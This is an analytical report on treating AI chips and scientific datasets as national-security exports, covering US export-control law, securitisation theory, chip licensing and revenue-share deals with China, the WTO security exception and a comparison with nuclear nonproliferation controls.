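# AI Chips and Scientific Data as National Security Exports, and the Comparison with Nuclear Weapons

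## What is being exported, and what it means to make it a security matter

An export control is a law that forbids sending listed goods, software or knowledge abroad without government permission. Governments have long applied such laws to weapons and nuclear material. More recently, the United States and some of its allies have applied them to the chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI), or to the machines that make those chips, and governments now have similar worries about large collections of scientific and technical data. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has gone further and likened selling advanced chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Deciding when it is right to treat a chip or a dataset like a nuclear export requires knowing what these goods are and how the law already handles them. It also helps to know what changes politically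 once a government declares a trade issue to be a matter of survival.

### Chips and computing power

A trained AI model consists of numbers called model weights, often hundreds of billions of them. Training adjusts these weights repeatedly to improve the model's outputs, and each round takes an enormous number of multiplications and additions. An AI chip can perform thousands of these calculations at once, while an ordinary processor performs only a few. Most AI chips descend from the graphics processing unit, or GPU, originally built to draw images on a screen. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) traces the present era of AI to around 2010–2012, when researchers began training their systems on GPUs. The same kind of chip also runs the finished model for its users. This computing power is usually called "compute".

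Developers need thousands of chips to finish a large training run in a reasonable time. Suppose a run takes 10²⁶ operations and a chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of the H100, which the American company Nvidia released in 2022. One chip would need about 3,200 years, while 30,000 chips working without any loss would finish in 39 days. In practice there are always losses, because a large model does not fit into one chip's memory and engineers have to split the work across chips that constantly exchange results. Developers therefore buy fast networking equipment along with the chips and put everything in one large data centre. Sastry and colleagues note that some specialised AI systems perform impressively with far less compute, which matters for any control on chips.

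Very few companies can supply these chips. Nvidia designs more of them than anyone else but owns no chip factory. It orders them from TSMC in Taiwan, which manufactures the great majority of the world's most advanced chips. TSMC prints the finest circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML supplies commercially. Sastry and colleagues argue that this concentration makes compute an unusually good place for governments to intervene. They also argue that it helps that chips are physical goods, because a data centre with thousands of them is hard to hide, a seller can withhold them, and officials can measure their computing power and write the measurement into a rule.

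### Data

This report uses "quantitative data" as a working term for large machine-readable collections of measurements or expert-made records. The law uses other categories, such as "technology", "software" and "sensitive personal data", and this mismatch causes some of the problems.

In biology, UK Biobank holds the genomes and health records of about half a million volunteers. In materials science, the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database, maintained by a German institute, records how atoms are arranged in more than 200,000 crystalline compounds. A researcher looking for a better battery can train a model on it. A chip factory logs the temperature, gas flow and etching time of each step for each wafer, along with any defects found later. A competitor with those logs could skip years of trial and error. In commercial AI training, companies pay people to write model answers or grade a system's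 attempts. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate of $5 billion for this data-labelling market in 2023, with much of the work going to developing countries where wages are lower. Some of this data therefore crosses a border before anyone trains a model on it.

Export controls on data have to work before the first transfer, because the recipient can then copy the data with almost no effort while the sender still has the original. A government has some chance of enforcing controls on chips even after they are exported, since each chip is a physical object in one place and the government can look for it.

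### How a dual-use control works

AI chips are dual-use, meaning they have civilian and military uses. The same chip can help a hospital read scans and help an army choose targets, so officials look at the transaction as well as the chip itself.

The main US authority is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under it, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses dual-use exports and writes the detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The Act, which has no expiry date, replaced a 1979 statute that lapsed for the last time in 2001. For the seventeen years in between, presidents kept the licensing system going by declaring a national emergency and invoking emergency economic powers (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*, 2021).

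A Californian company that wants to sell a rack of AI chips to a data-centre operator in Malaysia must first ask whether the chips are subject to the EAR. They are, because BIS's *Part 734* applies the regulations to everything inside the United States, even goods in transit between two foreign countries, and to everything of US origin wherever it is. The company may still not need a licence. To find out, it looks for the chip on the Commerce Control List, which sorts items by their technical characteristics. The current thresholds for AI chips depend largely on total processing performance, which is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. Goods that are subject to the EAR but not on the list are labelled EAR99, and exporters can ship most of them to most places without a licence.

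Whether a sale needs a licence also depends on the destination, the end user who will receive the chips, and the end use they are meant for. Even an EAR99 item may need a licence if the buyer is on the Entity List, the US list of foreign organisations to which exports need a special licence. Once the company applies, the outcome depends heavily on which review policy BIS applies. BIS reviews some applications under a presumption of denial, which means it refuses them unless it sees an exceptional reason to approve, and others case by case, deciding on the facts with no starting presumption.

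The obligations still apply to the chips after delivery. If the Malaysian operator sells them to a company in China, that sale is a re-export, which BIS defines as a shipment from one foreign country to another. It may require American permission even though no American takes part.

US rules also apply to many foreign-made goods. One test is how much of a product's value comes from controlled American content. Suppose a German firm builds a $1 million machine with $200,000 of controlled American parts, a share of 20 percent. Under the general rule, the firm can sell it to China without regard to the EAR, because the cut-off for China is 25 percent, but not to Iran, where the cut-off is 10 percent. BIS has abolished the cut-off for certain advanced chipmaking machines bound for Macau or for Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. If such a machine contains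 even one American integrated circuit of a listed type, it falls under the EAR unless one of the stated exclusions applies. Another test is how the product was made. A foreign product with no American parts can still fall under the EAR if it is the "direct product" of specified American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose major equipment is such a product. Chip factories in Taiwan use American software and tools, so BIS can use this test to regulate chips that have never entered the United States.

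Sharing knowledge can count as an export even if nothing crosses a border. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines exports to include releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which lawyers call a deemed export. A conversation may be enough, since BIS's *§ 734.15 Release* covers oral and written exchanges as well as any visual inspection that reveals the technology. This affects universities most. The University of Pittsburgh's *Deemed Exports* warns staff that a foreign student's part in research on controlled technology may raise deemed export issues, even when all the work happens on an American campus.

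Datasets fit this scheme badly. The EAR cover information mainly as "technology", which is roughly what a person needs to know to develop, produce or use an item. BIS states that information outside this definition is not subject to the regulations, except under the boycott rules. A chip factory's process logs fit the definition well, but half a million human genomes do not obviously fit, since they contain no instructions for making or operating anything. The regulations also exclude published information and the results of fundamental research, which covers a great deal of science. A government that wants to keep such data in the country needs some other law.

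The most sensitive nuclear exports also fall outside the EAR, in their case because BIS has no jurisdiction over items that certain other agencies exclusively control. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission controls exports of reactor equipment, and the Department of Energy controls exports of technology for producing special nuclear materials, such as enriched uranium, that can fuel a reactor or a bomb. Taken literally, a proposal that the United States handle chips like nuclear exports would put them under a different body of law and different agencies, a much larger change than requiring a stricter licence from BIS.

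### Securitisation

Export controls like these do not require anyone to claim that the nation's survival is at stake. Fergusson and colleagues recount that Congress kept export controls after the Second World War mainly because foreign demand for scarce American goods was raising prices at home, and that its 1949 statute listed protection of the domestic economy alongside foreign policy and national security. Claiming that survival is at stake changes the politics. Political scientists use the term "securitisation" for presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that an audience accepts measures outside normal politics.

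Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, of the Copenhagen School, set out the theory in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains its parts with quotations from the book. The theory starts from the idea that some utterances are actions, as when a person marries by saying "I do" at a wedding. An official who calls something an existential threat also changes its status, regardless of how much harm it does. Road accidents kill far more people than terrorism, yet only terrorism has led to mass surveillance and the suspension of civil rights.

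In the theory, a securitising actor, usually someone with authority, claims that something is under threat. For chips, the actor might be a president, a commerce secretary or the head of an AI company, and the thing under threat (the book's term is "referent object") might be the country's military lead. If an audience accepts the claim, exceptional measures become possible, such as stopping a private company from selling a commercial product to willing customers. Until then, the claim is only a "securitizing move", which can fail. *The Securitization of Semiconductors* (2026) applies the theory to both Washington and Beijing, and describes each government as framing control of the whole chip supply chain as a matter of national security.

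The audience is the theory's weak point. The review article *'Securitization' revisited* reports that, in the 1998 book, the claim need only resonate enough to make the measure possible, and that later scholars have struggled to say how to detect this. Some treat a change of policy as the sign. Others distinguish moral support from a formal mandate. In 2003, for example, Tony Blair took Britain to war in Iraq with Parliament's agreement but without the public's support. Chip controls pose a different problem, because Congress gave its formal consent in 2018 as a general power over dual-use goods, and BIS can add a chip to the list without a new vote.

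It is also debatable whether a licence requirement is exceptional. On a strict reading of the 1998 book, a routine measure under a permanent statute looks like normal politics. But the review article describes a newer school of research that finds governments building exceptional policies from ordinary laws. On that view, a policy can be exceptional without breaking the ordinary rules. American export law supports the newer school. The licensing system ran on emergency powers until 2018 and on an ordinary statute afterwards, and the change would have made little difference to exporters applying for licences.

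An issue can also stop being treated as a security matter. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde call this desecuritisation, the "shifting of issues out of emergency mode" and back into ordinary bargaining, and they prefer it in the long run, partly because of the security dilemma. A state cannot prove to others that its defensive steps are defensive, so they take precautions and everyone ends up less safe. Chip controls can create this problem, since a rule that the US government intends as a limit on weapons can look to the Chinese government like an attempt to hold back a whole economy. *Reconstructing desecuritisation* (2011) identifies four ways an issue can leave emergency mode. Officials may discuss it in calmer terms while the larger conflict continues, or another threat may replace it. The parties may resolve the danger and return the issue to open debate. Or the issue may drop out of politics,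 along with the people it still endangers. A government that relaxes its chip licensing has therefore not necessarily concluded that the danger has passed.

The main criticism of the theory is that it explains how people come to accept a threat but not whether the threat is real. Knudsen (2001), in *Post-Copenhagen Security Studies*, complains that Wæver treats the word "security" as the whole event and deliberately disregards what it refers to. Knudsen concedes that politicians sometimes imagine threats, but argues that large numbers of them seldom imagine the same one at the same time. That last point looks weaker now, because two years later a majority of Americans wrongly believed that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction ready to use. The main objection still holds, since a scholar could document every speech and vote behind the chip controls and still not know whether a particular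 cluster of chips would help the Chinese military build a better missile.

Rita Floyd, in *Symposium introduction*, accepts that actors construct security issues but holds that only a real threat can justify breaking the normal rules. Floyd adapts four tests from the ethics of war. There must be an objective threat to the survival or essential character of something that deserves defending. The actor must sincerely intend to defend it. The expected good must exceed the expected harm, and only the protection itself counts as good, so extra sales for domestic chipmakers would not help the case. Finally, the exceptional measure must be more likely to succeed than less harmful alternatives. Floyd allows that no real case may ever have met these tests. Much of the argument for chip controls concerns relative military advantage, which is serious but often well short of existential. By Floyd's standard,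 such an argument could support an ordinary licensing rule without supporting emergency treatment.

The nuclear comparison raises three questions that should be kept separate. The first is whether governments have securitised chips and data, which we can settle from speeches, statutes and the reactions of legislatures and allies. The second is whether the threat is real, which depends on what a buyer could do with the chips or data and whether the buyer could get them elsewhere. The third is whether the nuclear comparison is accurate. Answering it requires comparing the goods and the control systems with their nuclear counterparts, since a threat can be real and still bear little resemblance to a nuclear one.

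## How chips and data moved from supply-chain policy to national security

In early 2021 the American government was worried mainly about a shortage of chips. Carmakers had cancelled orders when the pandemic began, and chip factories had given the capacity to makers of laptops and phones. Car assembly lines then stopped because they lacked parts that cost a few dollars. President Biden ordered a review of supply chains that February, and the reviewers reported in June that the American share of world chipmaking capacity had fallen from 37 percent in 1990 to 12 percent. Congress responded with the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, which provided about $52 billion in subsidies for domestic factories and research.

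The US government already restricted some chip sales on security grounds, but mainly sales to particular buyers. In 2015 BIS put four Chinese supercomputing institutions on the Entity List because it believed their machines, which ran on American processors, were used for nuclear weapons work. In 2019 it added Huawei, a maker of phones and network equipment. A Chinese internet company that was not on the list could still buy the best processors Nvidia sold.

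### From staying ahead to the largest possible lead

US policy on AI chips shifted from supply chains to national security within about six weeks in 2022. At the end of August, Nvidia disclosed that BIS had instructed it by letter to seek a licence before selling its two best AI chips to China. *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2022) gave the public reasoning on 16 September. Sullivan began with the CHIPS Act, which he called a bigger investment than the Manhattan Project in real terms, and then turned to export controls. He said earlier governments had used a "sliding scale" on which the United States needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead, but that it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips.

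If American firms sell the fifth generation of a chip and Chinese buyers may have only the third, the gap is two generations. Under a sliding scale, the limit rises to the fourth generation when the sixth comes out, so the gap stays the same. Under a fixed limit, the gap grows with each new generation. Sullivan also said that sanctions had forced Russia to use chips from dishwashers in military equipment. He concluded from this that export controls could harm adversaries as well as prevent a danger, and could in time weaken them on the battlefield.

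The securitising actor is easy to identify here, but Sullivan spoke of protecting a lead, which falls short of a threat to survival. When BIS published the new controls on 7 October, it made the more alarming claim that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to design and test weapons (including nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles), speed up military decisions, and run surveillance that violated human rights. Bradford, Li and Waxman report in *How Domestic Institutions Shape the Global Tech War* that officials meant to cut off the chips behind China's military modernisation and surveillance "as well as its broader economy". That broader aim needs a much larger justification than damaging a missile programme does.

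Bradford and colleagues also point out that civilian products now need more advanced chips than weapons do. A new iPhone may use three-nanometre chips, while the latest American stealth fighter still has systems built on ninety-nanometre chips from twenty years ago. The military case for the October controls therefore depends mainly on how large clusters of chips in a data centre can help people design weapons, plan operations or read intelligence, and very little on the chips inside weapons. The help these clusters provide is harder to observe and easier to exaggerate.

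The letter to Nvidia came before Sullivan's speech, so the speech explained a decision that officials had already begun to carry out. Congress had given BIS the power to make that decision four years earlier, in the 2018 Act. The Act also contains the core of Sullivan's argument, since it states that national security requires American leadership in science and technology. But its next sentence states that such leadership requires American companies to compete in world markets, so a president can cite the Act either to stop chip sales or to allow them.

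The United States still had to persuade the Netherlands and Japan, whose firms make machines that China would need to produce its own advanced chips. American rules alone could not reliably stop those firms from selling the machines to China. Both governments introduced their own export controls in 2023, but neither named China in its rule, which suggests that they were more willing to adopt controls than to endorse the American reasoning for them.

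### From privacy to strategic asset

For most of the internet era, American officials treated data as a matter of privacy and commerce. Privacy law protected patients and consumers, and trade negotiators pressed other countries to let data cross borders freely. Data first became a security concern in company takeovers. A 2018 law let the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases of American companies, examine investments in firms that hold sensitive personal data. The following year, the committee pushed the Chinese owner of the dating app Grindr to sell it. In 2022, Biden told the committee to consider risks to Americans' data, which Sullivan mentioned in his speech the next day. In 2023, the United States stopped supporting free data flows in talks at the World Trade Organization (WTO), and in 2024 Biden used emergency powers to restrict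 the sale of bulk personal data to China and some other countries.

In all these cases the feared harm was to identifiable people. A foreign service might blackmail an official with a medical record or track a soldier's phone to a base. The more recent concern is what a rival could build with data. The Trump administration's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) describes high-quality data as a "national strategic asset" and warns that adversaries have moved ahead in collecting scientific data. In November 2025 President Trump ordered the Genesis Mission, a programme to train AI on the government's scientific datasets, and compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. China's State Council had already called data a basic strategic resource in 2015, and in 2020 Beijing listed it as a factor of production beside land, labour, capital and technology.

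These are different claims, and evidence for one does little to support the other. A stolen list of soldiers' addresses is dangerous no matter how many countries have a copy, while losing a collection of battery measurements, which contains no one's secrets, matters only if it gives a competitor an advantage. The government has also acted on the two claims differently. For personal data, it moved from warning to emergency restrictions. For scientific data, it has so far mainly built and pooled collections at home, which is roughly where chip policy stood when Congress passed the CHIPS Act. In the Copenhagen School's terms, American officials have securitised personal data, but for most scientific data they have made a securitising move that has not yet produced an exceptional measure.

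### A reframing or a return

In *Knowledge Regulation and National Security in Postwar America* (2022), the historians Mario Daniels and John Krige give strong reasons to doubt that controlling technical knowledge for national security is new. They trace American controls on unclassified technical knowledge back to the First World War and argue that export control has long governed knowledge as well as goods. One turning point came in 1976, when a Pentagon panel under J. Fred Bucy, an executive at the chipmaker Texas Instruments, advised the government to worry less about finished products and more about design and manufacturing know-how. A buyer with that know-how can make as many machines as it likes instead of having only the one it bought. The factory process logs now in dispute are the kind of know-how Bucy's panel meant.

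The government applied this thinking to scientists too. In 1980 the Commerce Department warned the organisers of a conference on bubble memory, a type of computer storage, that presenting papers to Soviet-bloc researchers could require a licence, and the organisers withdrew the invitations. Later in the decade American officials extended the argument to Japan, a military ally, because its chip companies were beating American ones. Daniels and Krige treat this as when "economic security" entered export policy.

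Export controls on computers are an even closer precedent. From about 1950 the United States and its allies coordinated their embargo of the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom, whose lists came to include computers. In 1977 the Carter administration refused to let the Soviet Union buy a Cyber 76, one of the fastest American machines, for the stated purpose of weather forecasting. Officials feared that the Soviet Union would use it for military work, which is also the worry about AI chips today. In the 1960s the United States had blocked the sale to France of a large computer that would have helped the French design a hydrogen bomb.

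In the 1990s the United States rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second, adjusted for the length of the numbers that each operation handled. The current measure, total processing performance, also combines speed with bit length. Officials kept raising the export limit in the 1990s as ordinary computers got faster. In 1999 Apple ran an advertisement that showed tanks surrounding its new desktop computer and boasted that the government classed it as a weapon. Washington soon raised the limit again.

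The Cold War export-control instruments have returned largely unchanged. Sullivan changed their aim, since his predecessors had let the performance limit on exports to China rise with the technology. The Soviet Union was never an important customer for American computer companies, whereas China, including Hong Kong, supplied about a quarter of Nvidia's revenue in the financial year before the controls. CoCom's members also agreed their lists jointly, while the United States acted first in 2022 and persuaded its allies afterwards. The present data controls also look like a return to Cold War practice where they cover know-how, but there is no real Cold War precedent for controlling half a million genomes, because the older rules covered knowledge of how to make things.

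### Rules without prior consultation

Securitisation should lead to measures outside normal politics, and BIS's rulemaking is a good place to look for them. An American agency must normally publish a draft rule, take public comments and answer the serious ones before the rule binds anyone. People harmed by the rule can then ask a court to strike it down. In the 2018 Act, Congress exempted export controls from these requirements and from the usual route to judicial review, though companies can still bring constitutional claims. BIS used this freedom in October 2022, when parts of the new controls took effect on the day of their release.

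The exemption continues a practice older than the chip dispute. The 1979 export control statute contained much the same one, and Congress made an exception in 2018 by requiring a comment period before BIS controls newly identified "emerging and foundational" technologies. The procedure is unusual compared with the way the government regulates air pollution or medicines, but routine compared with earlier export controls.

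The November 2026 rule, which restricts the supply of chips to data centres that rent substantial computing power to Chinese companies, followed this pattern. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the rule took effect on publication, on 19 November, and the public had until 19 January 2027 to comment. The law firm adds that some of the changes were not generally expected and will have major consequences for many industries.

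There was also some doubt about whether BIS could regulate rented computing power. Mayer Brown (2026), another law firm, noted in June that companies had long relied on three BIS opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 to treat remote access as outside export control. A bill then before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would have expressly given BIS this authority, and Mayer Brown took the bill as a sign that legislators thought new authority was necessary. BIS acted without the bill by applying the licence requirement to the chips that go into the data centre. This is a better example of an exceptional measure than the missing comment period, because officials used an ordinary statute to do something that Congress was still debating.

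American officials are investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that provides computing power to Chinese firms, for possible diversion.

BIS (2026) announced the rule on 15 November. According to the press release, the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, although Congress gave the power to make such rules to the Commerce Department. A scholar of securitisation might read this as evidence that control of chips had moved from a licensing office to the president's security staff.

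The press release looks more like the next step in an ordinary dispute between departments, which fits the timing better. Two days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained on television that his department and several others had wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List for months, "but Commerce has the pen", as Lotz quotes him. It is unclear whether the line in the press release was meant to credit the Treasury or hold it responsible. Either way, Commerce kept control of the subject. Wang (2026), in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole Ahead Of Trump Meeting*, notes that the rule leaves the Commerce Secretary wide discretion over which buyers will need more safeguards.

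The same press release refers to "super intelligence (SI) chips" because the US government has renamed artificial intelligence. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that the word "artificial" made the technology seem fake and that government documents would use "super intelligence" instead (Lee, 2026, *US diplomats told to use term ‘super intelligence’ not ‘artificial intelligence’*). An executive order then applied the change to every department (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*), and the White House has since used the term for a children's competition. The State Department's version of the instruction did not change legal language (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026, *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications*). Superintelligence usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond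 human abilities, and a government that believed it was exporting one would have reason to invoke survival. After the renaming, however, the phrase reveals almost nothing about how dangerous BIS thinks the chips are, and anyone who measures securitisation by counting alarming words in official texts from late 2026 will overstate it.

Plainer evidence comes from Congress. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, welcomed the rule by saying that the best American chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". As a legislator, he was part of the audience for the security claim, and he accepted it and repeated it in stronger terms. His statement does not establish whether the chips were in fact not for sale to China.

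### Selling permission

In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a weaker chip designed to comply with earlier export limits. In July it reversed the decision. In August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from Chinese sales of the H20 and a comparable AMD chip in return for export licences. Trump said that he had asked for 20 percent and that Huang had bargained him down. Bessent called the arrangement a "beta test" that the government might extend to other industries.

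Trump defended the August deal by calling the H20 obsolete. In December, he announced that China could also buy the H200 if the United States received 25 percent. He could not defend this sale the same way, because the H200 is between six and seven times as powerful as the H20 by the government's measure of processing performance. In January 2026, BIS replaced the presumption of denial for such chips with case-by-case review, subject to conditions.

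Apart from the money, officials defended this by arguing that if American companies refused to sell, Chinese customers would buy from Huawei, which would spend the income on better chips, and Chinese programmers would write their software for Huawei's products. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July 2025 that he wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Supporters added that sales to China pay for research at Nvidia, and that the newest generation of chips would still be withheld from China. In the January rule, BIS presented the change as necessary for "the national security benefits of U.S. leadership in artificial intelligence". Sullivan had used the same goal, technological leadership, to justify the opposite policy. Because that goal can support either a ban or a sale, choosing between them depends on facts about Huawei's production and Chinese demand.

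According to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026), a House Foreign Affairs Committee report found that by 11 May 2026 BIS had approved 879,868 H200-class chips for companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the number requested. Of these, 272,000 were for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, all of which the Pentagon has identified as having ties to the Chinese military. BIS replied that applicants had to meet significant extra security requirements. Approval does not mean a sale took place, and Nvidia described its actual shipments as limited and lawful. By late November Nvidia had stopped shipping, and Bessent said the proper restrictions were in place.

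If the chips threatened national survival, a fee of 25 percent of their price would not make up for the danger, and the government would be taking money to let its enemy arm. The fee does not make the chips any less useful to an army. By Floyd's standard, under which only protection counts as a benefit, the revenue should play no part in deciding whether to allow the sales.

A fee makes more sense if the danger is a matter of degree. Governments tax many things that do some harm, and a charge that made chips more expensive would slow purchases somewhat. Officials could then accept a modest loss of advantage in return for revenue. This position is coherent, but anyone who holds it has to accept that the threat is not existential and that a price may be the right tool. The fee also gives the government a financial reason to approve sales. If each of the approved chips sold for $30,000, the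 government's 25 percent share would come to about $6.6 billion, which a president would have to give up to block the sales.

The administration has also suspended a security rule as part of a trade deal that involved no fee. In September 2025 BIS extended the Entity List's restrictions to foreign companies at least half owned by listed ones. Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Significantly Expands Application of Export Control Restricted Party Lists* (2025) reports that the White House announced a one-year suspension on 1 November, after trade talks with China. China suspended new controls on rare earths, the metals that many magnets and electronics need. BIS (2025) said in its notice that the American rule would return on 10 November 2026 and that the agency would keep evaluating the security interests in the meantime.

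This is weaker evidence against the security claim than it appears, because states also bargain over things they regard as extremely dangerous. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on their nuclear missiles for decades. In those talks, however, each side gave up some of its own weapons in return for a reduction in the other's, whereas the rare-earth bargain gave China easier access to American technology in return for materials that American factories needed. The bargain does show a government under pressure, which may give up a measure it still thinks useful. The revenue deals are harder to explain this way, because China did not demand them.

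### Whether the government may charge for an export licence

The charge on chip exports may be unlawful. The US Constitution forbids any "Tax or Duty" on articles exported from any state, and the Supreme Court has applied the ban strictly. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the government defended a harbour charge of 0.125 percent of the value of exported cargo as a fee for services. The Court unanimously held that it was a tax, because the value of the cargo did not reflect how much the exporter used the harbour. A charge of 15 or 25 percent of a chip's price is even less likely to match the cost of reviewing an application.

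The 2018 Act creates a second problem because it bars the government from charging any fee for submitting, processing or considering a licence application. Nvidia and AMD could not lawfully make the sale without agreeing to pay, which weakens the argument defenders can make that the payments are voluntary and therefore neither a tax nor a fee. A court may never decide the question, because the companies prefer paying to losing the market and few others could show the direct injury needed to sue.

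The administration used a more careful method for the H200. In January 2026 Trump imposed a 25 percent tariff on imports of certain advanced chips under a 1962 law that allows tariffs when imports threaten national security. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and the January rules require chips bound for China to be tested in the United States first. The government can therefore collect its share as an import duty, which the Constitution allows. A challenger could argue that chips for American data centres are exempt, so the duty falls largely on goods that are about to leave. The national security finding is also awkward, because it treats the import of a chip as a threat when the chip is only passing through on its way to China.

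### Commercial aims and military-civil fusion

According to Modern Diplomacy's *The Securitization of Everything* (2026), American allies came to wonder whether the controls reflected real security concerns or "commercial competition dressed up as security". The officials responsible for the controls gave them some grounds for suspicion. Domino Theory's *Semiconductor Sanctions* quotes an article that Sullivan co-wrote before taking office, which argued that competition with China would ultimately depend on how well each country managed its economy. It also quotes Gina Raimondo, Biden's Commerce Secretary, as saying that competition was increasingly about technology and chips "rather than just tanks and missiles".

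However, the 2022 controls do not look like ordinary protectionism. Governments that want to help their companies usually keep foreign goods out, but these rules stopped an American company from selling to one of its largest markets. Nvidia warned that the first letter alone put $400 million of sales at risk in one quarter. Commercial motives remain possible, since American AI developers may have gained from keeping chips away from Chinese rivals, but the company with the most obvious interest opposed the policy. The revenue deals fit the critics' account much better, because the government took a direct share of the sales.

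The main reply to the critics is China's policy of military-civil fusion, which Xi Jinping made a national strategy in the mid-2010s. It encourages civilian companies, universities and the armed forces to share technology and supply one another. Modern Diplomacy argues that when a state deliberately joins its civilian and military sectors, outsiders cannot easily separate economic competition from security. An American exporter may sell a chip to an internet company in good faith, with no way to know whether a military laboratory will use it.

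*Silicon Twist* (2022), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, identified 97 AI chips in the Chinese military's public purchase contracts from 2020, nearly all designed by American companies. This is direct evidence that the military bought commercial American chips, though the number is tiny beside the hundreds of thousands in a large AI data centre, and secret contracts would not appear in the sample.

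In *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai argue that the policy is partly an aspiration, that China has struggled to carry it out, and that American officials exaggerate when they treat every Chinese company as an arm of the military. The United States also encourages its technology companies to work with its armed forces. Military-civil fusion therefore justifies suspicion about where a chip will end up, and helps to explain why BIS does not simply trust a buyer's promise, but it cannot by itself show that a particular sale would help the military. That suspicion is also hard to reconcile with a policy of approving large sales to companies that the Pentagon has named.

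### The security exception in trade law

International trade law provides an outside test of these claims. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which the WTO administers, forbids members to restrict exports by means other than "duties, taxes or other charges". An export ban or a restrictive licensing system is therefore presumptively illegal under GATT, while an export tax is not. American law is nearly the reverse, since the Constitution forbids export taxes and the 2018 Act permits export bans. A tax on sales to China alone would still be subject to GATT's separate rule against treating members differently.

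Under the exception in Article XXI, a member may take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" if the action falls into one of three categories. It may relate to fissionable materials, such as enriched uranium, or the materials they are derived from. It may relate to trade in arms, or in other goods that directly or indirectly supply a military establishment. Or it may be taken in time of war or "other emergency in international relations". The WTO's agreement on services, which would cover rented computing power, contains a similar exception.

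The United States has argued for years that the words "which it considers" leave the whole matter to each member. WTO panels, which judge disputes between members, disagree. The first panel to rule on the point, in 2019, heard Ukraine's complaint that Russia was blocking Ukrainian goods in transit. It ruled that a panel can decide whether one of the listed circumstances exists. If one does, the member may define its own essential security interests in good faith, but the measure must be at least a plausible way to protect them. Russia won because its relations with Ukraine since 2014 were plainly an emergency, but the panel added that political or economic differences between members are not enough on their own to count as one.

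Two panels applied this approach to the United States in December 2022 and ruled against it. One found that a worldwide surplus of steel was not an emergency that could justify American tariffs. The other, which reviewed a rule requiring goods from Hong Kong to be labeled "China", described an emergency as a breakdown or near-breakdown in relations between members. The United States rejected both rulings and appealed. The appeals blocked the rulings in practice, because the WTO's Appellate Body has had too few members to hear cases since 2019, largely because Washington refused to approve new ones. China filed a complaint about the chip controls, also in December 2022. Even if China won, the United States could block that ruling in the same way.

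On the panels' reading, chip controls fit the exception only in part. The emergency category fits poorly, because it is hard to describe the United States and China as close to a breakdown in relations when they trade on a vast scale, hold summits and negotiate the sale of the same chips. The military supply category fits better. It could cover a refusal to sell to a weapons laboratory or a defence-linked supercomputing centre, and military-civil fusion helps to extend it to companies that pass technology on to the armed forces. It is harder to extend to every buyer in China, and each licence that BIS grants to a company on the Pentagon's list would help China argue that the United States does not take the danger seriously. A government that restricts uranium sales can rely on the words "fissionable materials" in the treaty, while one that restricts chip sales must first prove a connection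 to a military establishment or an emergency.

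## How nuclear exports are controlled

Nuclear exports are controlled in three different ways, and treating chips like nuclear exports could mean any of them. The main nuclear treaty forbids the transfer of nuclear weapons. It allows trade in uranium, plutonium and reactors if international inspectors can check what the buyer does with them. Equipment with both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses needs only a dual-use licence, like those already required for AI chips.

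### The treaty and the supplier groups

The ban on transferring nuclear weapons comes from Article I of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, which opened for signature in 1968. The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which means the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. These five promise not to transfer nuclear weapons "to any recipient whatsoever" and not to help any state outside the five acquire them. The other members promise not to make or receive them. Amodei's image of selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, taken literally, describes a sale that no export licence could permit. The five may still help one another. *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (Kerr and Nikitin, 2026) notes that American law lets the government give foreign governments information and certain components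 related to nuclear weapons. Britain has long been the main recipient.

Article III of the treaty restricts what members may supply to non-nuclear-weapon states for peaceful purposes. Members may supply nuclear material, or equipment "especially designed or prepared" to process, use or produce the kinds that can fuel a bomb, only if the nuclear material involved comes under safeguards. Safeguards are the accounting and inspections the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The treaty does not list this equipment, so in 1971 the main suppliers formed the Zangger Committee to agree on a list. They called it the trigger list because supplying anything on it triggers the requirement for safeguards.

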